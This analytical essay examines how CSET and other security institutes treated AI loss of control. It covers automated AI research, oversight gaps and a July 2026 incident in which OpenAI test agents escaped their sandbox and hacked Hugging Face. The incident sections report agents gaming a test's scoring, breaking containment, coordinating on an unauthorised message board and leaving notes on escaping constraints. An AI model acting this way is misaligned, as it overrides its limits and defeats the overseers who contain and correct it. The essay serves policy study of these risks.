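An agent that tries to avoid interruption is a small example of a larger danger, loss of control. CSET's attention to this danger grew gradually. In 2021 Arnold and Toner devoted one sentence to systems that might resist control, and in 2023 the frontier roundtable listed self-copying and awareness of testing among worrying capabilities. Toner raised the subject more directly in the Senate in 2024, and CSET published a full report on one route to loss of control in January 2026. Six months later, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company.

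### What Toner told the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Toner, CSET's director of strategy, testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI insiders' views of oversight. She had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focuses on the gap between how leading AI companies discuss their work and how everyone else does. According to TIME, she said the biggest gap concerned AGI, which the companies treat as a serious goal. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, was also on the witness list (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

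Toner (2026) summed up her testimony more bluntly in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, writing that the companies are trying to build machines that can outwit any human and do not know whether they will be able to steer them. This is a claim about loss of control, since people could hardly switch off a machine that outmanoeuvred them. She presented it as a description of what the companies believe they are doing, so senators could check it against the companies' own statements. Those statements are weaker evidence that anyone will succeed, because sounding ambitious helps a company raise money.

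### The July 2025 workshop

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports where participants agreed and disagreed at CSET's closed-door workshop on automated AI research. The workshop lasted a day and a half and included people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Several had already taken public positions. Thomas Larsen had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly produces machines far more capable than people. Sayash Kapoor, who took part in the discussion but did not help write the report, had co-written *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects slower change. Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also attended.

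The report defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, and counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation. Using a chatbot to fix a bug in a laboratory's code already counts. The participants disagreed about how far automation would go and whether it would reinforce itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1964, predicting that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

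Everyone agreed that companies already use their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. These anecdotes come from people who chose which successes to mention. Toner and her co-authors contrast them with a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

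### Less oversight and less time

Automating AI research could make AI more dangerous because people would see less of the research. If ten researchers run 100 experiments a week, each has ten results to read. If AI agents raise the number to 2,000, each would have 200. The researchers would read only a sample or ask another model to read the rest, much as companies already use models on a large scale to filter training data and grade answers. Errors could then reach the next model without a person noticing them.

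Several participants raised the more speculative possibility that a system might acquire a goal its designers did not want, either by accident in training or because somebody planted it. If that system were doing much of the research, it could use its position to pursue the goal, for instance by influencing how its successors learn.

Automation could also leave people less time to react. If research ran at four times today's pace, developers would make what is now six years of progress in the 18 months an agency might need to develop a test for a dangerous capability. The most advanced models inside companies might also pull further ahead of those that outsiders can use and study. A company that disliked these effects would still have reason to automate quickly, because its rivals would be doing so.

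### Four ways research could go

Participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues therefore describe four models of how it might proceed. The one they call Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering and has an exact formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the work that AI does, and s is how many times faster it does that share. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 percent of it 100 times faster. The AI's part shrinks from 80 days to 0.8, but people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times faster than before. If the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times.

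| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit from this formula |

In the Amdahl model, AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to come up with research programmes or run data centres. They remain closely involved, and research advances at a manageable pace.

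The *explosion* model assumes that no such task stays out of AI's reach. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and faster research soon removes each remaining obstacle. The gain over human researchers rises to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000, while people's understanding of the research falls towards zero.

The *fizzle* model starts the same way, but each advance becomes so much harder that research loses momentum. A simple example shows how the two models differ. Suppose every advance doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each advance needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Infinitely many advances would then fit into four years, which is impossible in practice, so something such as a shortage of chips would have to stop the series. If each advance instead needs three times as much work as the last,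 the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

In the *expanding pie* model, people keep finding new things to do. If AI does eight hours of a researcher's ten-hour workday, the researcher might spend those hours checking results or planning experiments that used to be too expensive. Progress can be very fast while people remain central to it.

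| Model | Work left to people | Pace | Consequence for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Almost none in the end | Faster and faster | Little oversight and little time |
| Fizzle | Little | Levels off early | Little oversight, but time to respond |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI cannot do | Faster, up to a ceiling | People stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | New tasks that keep appearing | Possibly very fast | People stay central but may be rushed |

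A fizzle would remove the danger of rapid progress, but a company could still end up with a research process its staff did not understand.

### Why evidence may not settle the dispute

Participants with strong views could explain away almost any result. If models keep failing at the apparently simple job of operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress will blame clumsy software and predict that models will catch up once it improves. If models take over most of a laboratory's coding, those who expect fast progress will say that this will speed up the automation of everything else. Those who expect slow progress will reply that coding was unusually easy to automate, because people can define a coding task and check the answer.

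Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. In the table, raising AI's share of the work from 50 to 80 percent adds less than 3 to the speed-up factor, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds more than 33. A laboratory on its way to an explosion would therefore look much like one about to hit a ceiling until AI had taken over nearly all the work. Officials who waited for proof might have little time left to act.

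Even full automation of AI research would not immediately change the rest of the world. A system that is excellent at AI research might need large amounts of new data to become good at medicine or manufacturing. Many fields also advance by trial and error, so scientists need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If these limits hold, governments would have some time between the automation of AI research and its large effects elsewhere. Some participants thought AI research skills would obviously transfer to other fields, while others thought they would transfer only with costly work in each field.

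### An intelligence explosion as a strategic surprise

Toner and colleagues call automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise". Security officials have long worried about surprise attacks, which succeed because the attacker hides its preparations or the defender misreads the signs. In the workshop's scenario, research accelerates enormously in secret inside a company. Outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world, with sudden and very large effects.

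The term "strategic surprise" suits CSET's readers because an intelligence agency can watch for an attack without thinking one likely. Participants disagreed widely about the chance of an explosion but broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should start preparing. Treating it as a strategic surprise lets officials act on that agreement in ways they already know, such as collecting indicators and making emergency plans. The comparison fails in one respect, because a government knows about its own surprise attack in advance, whereas a company that lost control of its own system would be as surprised as its rivals.

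Toner and her co-authors also suggest some of the usual national security measures: controls on computing power could slow competitors' automation, and the United States might gather intelligence on foreign AI companies. They blame competitive pressure for companies automating as fast as they can. Slowing a rival could relieve that pressure by lengthening the American lead, or increase it by convincing the rival that it is in a race. Toner and her co-authors do not work out which effect would be larger.

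### Indicators and transparency

Although evidence may not end the argument, the participants wanted more of it. They proposed indicators of three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Doing long tasks; doing loosely defined tasks; learning new skills while working | May give early warning | Hard to measure |
| Tests of research skills | Engineering; running experiments; proposing ideas; setting strategy | Repeatable numbers | Unlike real work |
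| Practice inside companies | Spending; hiring; size of the tasks given to AI; gap between internal and public models | Describes real use | May come late; companies may keep it secret |

Research skills can be ranked from engineering up to strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the top two, proposing ideas and setting strategy, and expected little evidence of progress in them until shortly before full automation. They suggested watching how quickly models progress through the lower-ranked skills instead. They marked only three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect now: models' ability to do long tasks, how fast training methods improve, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. The first has since become harder to use, because METR's estimates of it for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating.

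Most of this information belongs to companies, which release it selectively. The options for obtaining more range from informal requests to legal duties. Companies could give detailed data to the government and a general account to the public. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. Fixed requirements could also become outdated. Participants generally supported more openness but disagreed about how much should be compulsory.

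Whistleblower protection may matter most in an extreme case. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company can automate its research recklessly without breaking a law. Toner and colleagues point to California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, as a way to close this gap.

### What 2026 added

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the U.S. government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims the following month. It found some support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating their research. In one of Anthropic's experiments, models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent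 for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and two people are a very small comparison group.

AI's share of laboratory work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. If writing code took 40 percent of researchers' time, that half would be a fifth of their work, and research would be only 1.25 times faster even if AI wrote it instantly. A simple forecast by METR, which IFP also cites, has AI automating over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. By Amdahl's law, even the small share of tasks left could limit how much faster research gets, while automating everything could remove that limit.

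Evidence of a self-sustaining loop was still mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but IFP reports that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Full automation might only maintain the current pace if each advance takes more work than the last. Progress could also stall on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A steady trend therefore fits all four of the workshop's models, the difficulty Toner and her co-authors had predicted.

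Chan and colleagues offer a way to measure control itself, which CSET's list mostly lacks. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. In the earlier example, 2,000 experiments a week with 100 human reviews would leave 1,900 unreviewed. The gap need not grow, since agents leave detailed logs and AI tools could help people check them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record incidents in which an AI subverts its controls and check how many past errors reviewers caught.

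### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) notes that the researchers had deliberately switched off safety guardrails. They relied on a sandbox without internet access to contain the models.

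*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the models then found unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's internal network until they reached a computer with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, held what they needed to do well on the test. They used stolen passwords and more unknown flaws to break into its systems, where they reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials.

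The intrusion was under way on 11 July, according to a timeline by Attack Surface AI. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI system had driven it "end to end", as quoted in Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*. OpenAI named its own models as responsible on 21 July. According to CNAS, the available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of the escape only when Hugging Face went public. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards against misuse hindered the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

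According to early accounts, the models were trying to steal the test's answers. An independent investigation by METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Either aim makes this specification gaming. METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

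Other cases soon emerged. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, describes these as "markedly different" in an article calling for a kill switch, because an outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access and they did not have to break out. CNAS also repeats a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's systems, apparently telling future versions how to escape their constraints. It was unclear whether the notes were connected to the attack.

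### Classifying the attack

The headline of Booth's (2026) TIME article, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the incident as a loss of control, but CSET's own categories don't classify it as clearly.

| CSET category | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in | The models did skilfully what the test measured, on the wrong target |
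| Attack | Someone else's systems were the target | No person was attacking |
| Misuse | OpenAI had asked the models to hack | It wanted them to hack only inside the test |
| Loss of control | For days, nobody directed or stopped the agents | OpenAI could still identify the models and cut off their access |

"Accident" is the best single label for the incident, which was also a partial loss of control because the agents were temporarily free. Specification failed because the agents could score well without staying inside the test. Assurance failed because OpenAI neither contained the agents nor noticed that they had left. Robustness has little bearing on the case because the models handled unplanned conditions well. In Hoffmann's scheme, the incident would fall under AI failure and failure of human oversight.

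CSET's categories don't account for the agents' planning. CSET separates accidents from attacks by whether a person intended harm. No one did here, but Hugging Face faced an opponent that adapted to its defences, so advice for attacks would have helped it more than advice for accidents. The categories also don't cover copies of a model working together, which defeated OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

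CSET's scheme also does not measure how much control was lost. Researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026) said they would consider it a bigger loss if a model decided to copy itself onto other machines, and a different and harder problem if nobody could find the model or shut it off. The scheme could capture these differences by recording how long nobody was in control and what it took to regain control. In the Hugging Face case, nobody was in control for several days, and regaining control took ordinary repairs, including revoking credentials and fixing the flaws.

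### Oversight inside the companies

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Toner had asked OpenAI, three days after its disclosure, to share far more details so that others could learn from the attack. In her Fortune article of 28 July, she argued that the incident exposed a "blind spot" in policy. The White House had, in effect, begun to require companies to test their most advanced models before releasing them, but companies use such models internally before release, and one of the attackers was a model that no customer could buy.

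Toner proposed that companies run the same tests regularly, perhaps quarterly, on the best models they use internally. For the longer term, she looked to industries whose internal work is dangerous. Banking regulators place resident examiners in the offices of major banks, and laboratories that handle pathogens follow levels of protection that depend on the material. *When AI Builds AI* had already called for risk management of internal models and warned that the EU's AI Act might not cover internal use outside Europe, but Toner could now also cite the victim of the attack.

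She was right that no existing policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the public or even a government agency. IFP reached the same conclusion about the laws in California and New York. The attack also weakens the case for relying on informal disclosure, because a company cannot disclose what it does not know.

Quarterly tests are a weaker remedy than resident examiners. According to CNAS, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, so a company could build and replace its best model between two tests. The attack also happened during a test, with guardrails switched off, and more tests of this kind would create more opportunities for escape unless somebody also inspected the sandbox. Resident examiners could check the containment and monitoring that failed, but they would need enough expertise to notice what OpenAI's own staff missed.

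### How other security institutes treated the subject

Like CSET, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has explained loss of control to security officials. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) defines the term as a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The report borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack and then watch for them. Its seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model's behaviour.

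Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system. They take no position on the current level. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to place, because it began as a controlled test and ended in a real company's systems. A cautious analyst might call it an isolated incident, at level 2, while another could cite the escape from the sandbox as evidence for level 4.

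Their list of observed signs is also very broad. Under goal misgeneralisation they include security flaws that researchers found in about 12 percent of 7,700 files of AI-generated code. Insecure code is a real problem, but ordinary programmers write it too, so counting it as a sign of lost control could cause alarm for the wrong reason. CSET's indicators avoid this fault because they measure how much research AI does, but for the same reason they provide little evidence of whether a system is resisting its operators.

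CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) mentioned loss of control only in passing, along with automated cyberattacks and biological threats. It cited Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief on accidents and concentrated on what government needs for any AI emergency: awareness of new capabilities, quicker policymaking and plans for responding to incidents. After the attack, CNAS made misalignment its main subject and called for federal oversight of internal models. The attack appears to have changed CNAS's emphasis more than years of argument had. CSET, by contrast, had published its report six months before the attack.

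IFP identifies three risks of automated research: loss of control, concentrated power, and the spread of capabilities that favour attackers over defenders. It proposes that the government define in advance which research activities are too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

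| Institute | Place of loss of control | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2026 | A central danger of automated research | Indicators and openness |
| IST, February 2026 | The whole subject | Warning signs and levels |
| CNAS, November 2025 | One risk, in passing | Government readiness |
| IFP, August 2026 | One of three main risks | Thresholds that trigger a shift of resources |

These institutes share sources and people, so their four judgements are not independent. The Institute for Progress (IFP) based its list of what companies should disclose partly on CSET's, and Saif Khan, who helped to organise CSET's workshop, was a fellow at IFP. The institutes also all treat the subject as a security problem. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and spying on Chinese laboratories, but it also wants Washington and Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities,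 which goes further towards cooperation than CSET's report did.

### Counting CSET's publications

A review of 28 CSET briefs, studies and workshop reports gives a rough idea of how much of the center's safety work dealt with loss of control. They were published between December 2019 and January 2026 and cover how AI fails, does harm or might be made safer. The list is incomplete and leaves out op-eds, testimony, data tools and short explainers. A publication treats loss of control as a main subject if its summary presents people's loss of control over AI as a central danger. A looser rule also counts publications that discuss at some length what a system might do against its operators' wishes, or how they could keep control of it.

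| Group | Publications | Main subject | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults of machine learning and research on them (*Key Concepts*, *Exploring Clusters*, *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks on AI (*Hacking AI*, *Poison in the Well*, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents, harm, misuse and incidents (*AI Accidents*, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the two reporting briefs, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the misuse framework) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
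| Armed forces and rival states (*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, *AI Verification*, *Reducing the Risks*, *AI for Military Decision-Making*) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Standards, signals and proposed laws (*Repurposing the Wheel*, *Decoding Intentions*, *AI Governance at the Frontier*) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier models, agents and automated research (*Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, *Through the Chat Window*, *When AI Builds AI*) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
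| Total | 28 | 1 | 3 |

One of the 28 publications meets the strict rule, or about 4 percent, and three meet the looser one, or about 11 percent. Classifying the 2024 report on agents differently would change the looser total by one. Adding publications missing from the list could change both percentages, and a count of titles does not reflect how long or influential each one was.

All three came from workshops with outside experts, date from October 2023 or later, and list Toner as first author. She also co-wrote the 2021 brief with the single sentence on resistance. CSET's attention to loss of control has therefore depended heavily on Toner and the experts she invited, while most of its researchers worked on other dangers. She now runs the institute, and CSET's list of her 2026 commentary includes an Australian television interview about models that deceive people in tests.

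### Too much, too little or about right

Few outsiders have judged how CSET divides its attention between loss of control and ordinary failures, but their views of the danger imply different verdicts. Those who expect slow progress can point out that the Hugging Face attack exposed some datasets and credentials, whereas flawed software in welfare offices has hurt thousands of families. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new and asks why this event drew so much notice. On this view, CSET was right to spend most of its effort on ordinary failures, and a surge of interest in escaping models could take researchers away from them. But this argument relies on past harm, which is a poor guide to a disaster that would happen only once.

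A middle position starts from uncertainty about the danger. A CNAS (2025) commentary recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do to humanity. IFP likewise favours steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small, such as improving government expertise. *When AI Builds AI* fits this position, since it asks for information and preparation without predicting an intelligence explosion. Someone who holds this position might still object that a subject serious enough for preparatory action in 2026 deserved more than a sentence in 2021, when governments had more time.

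Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, writes that outside auditors for internal models, compulsory logs of what untested models do, and reports of serious incidents should have come years ago. The evidence from July supports the case for logs more strongly than the case for forecasts. A company could have recorded what an untested model was doing on its own network without believing in an intelligence explosion. If somebody had read such a log, it would have shown OpenAI, days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, that its agents had left the sandbox.
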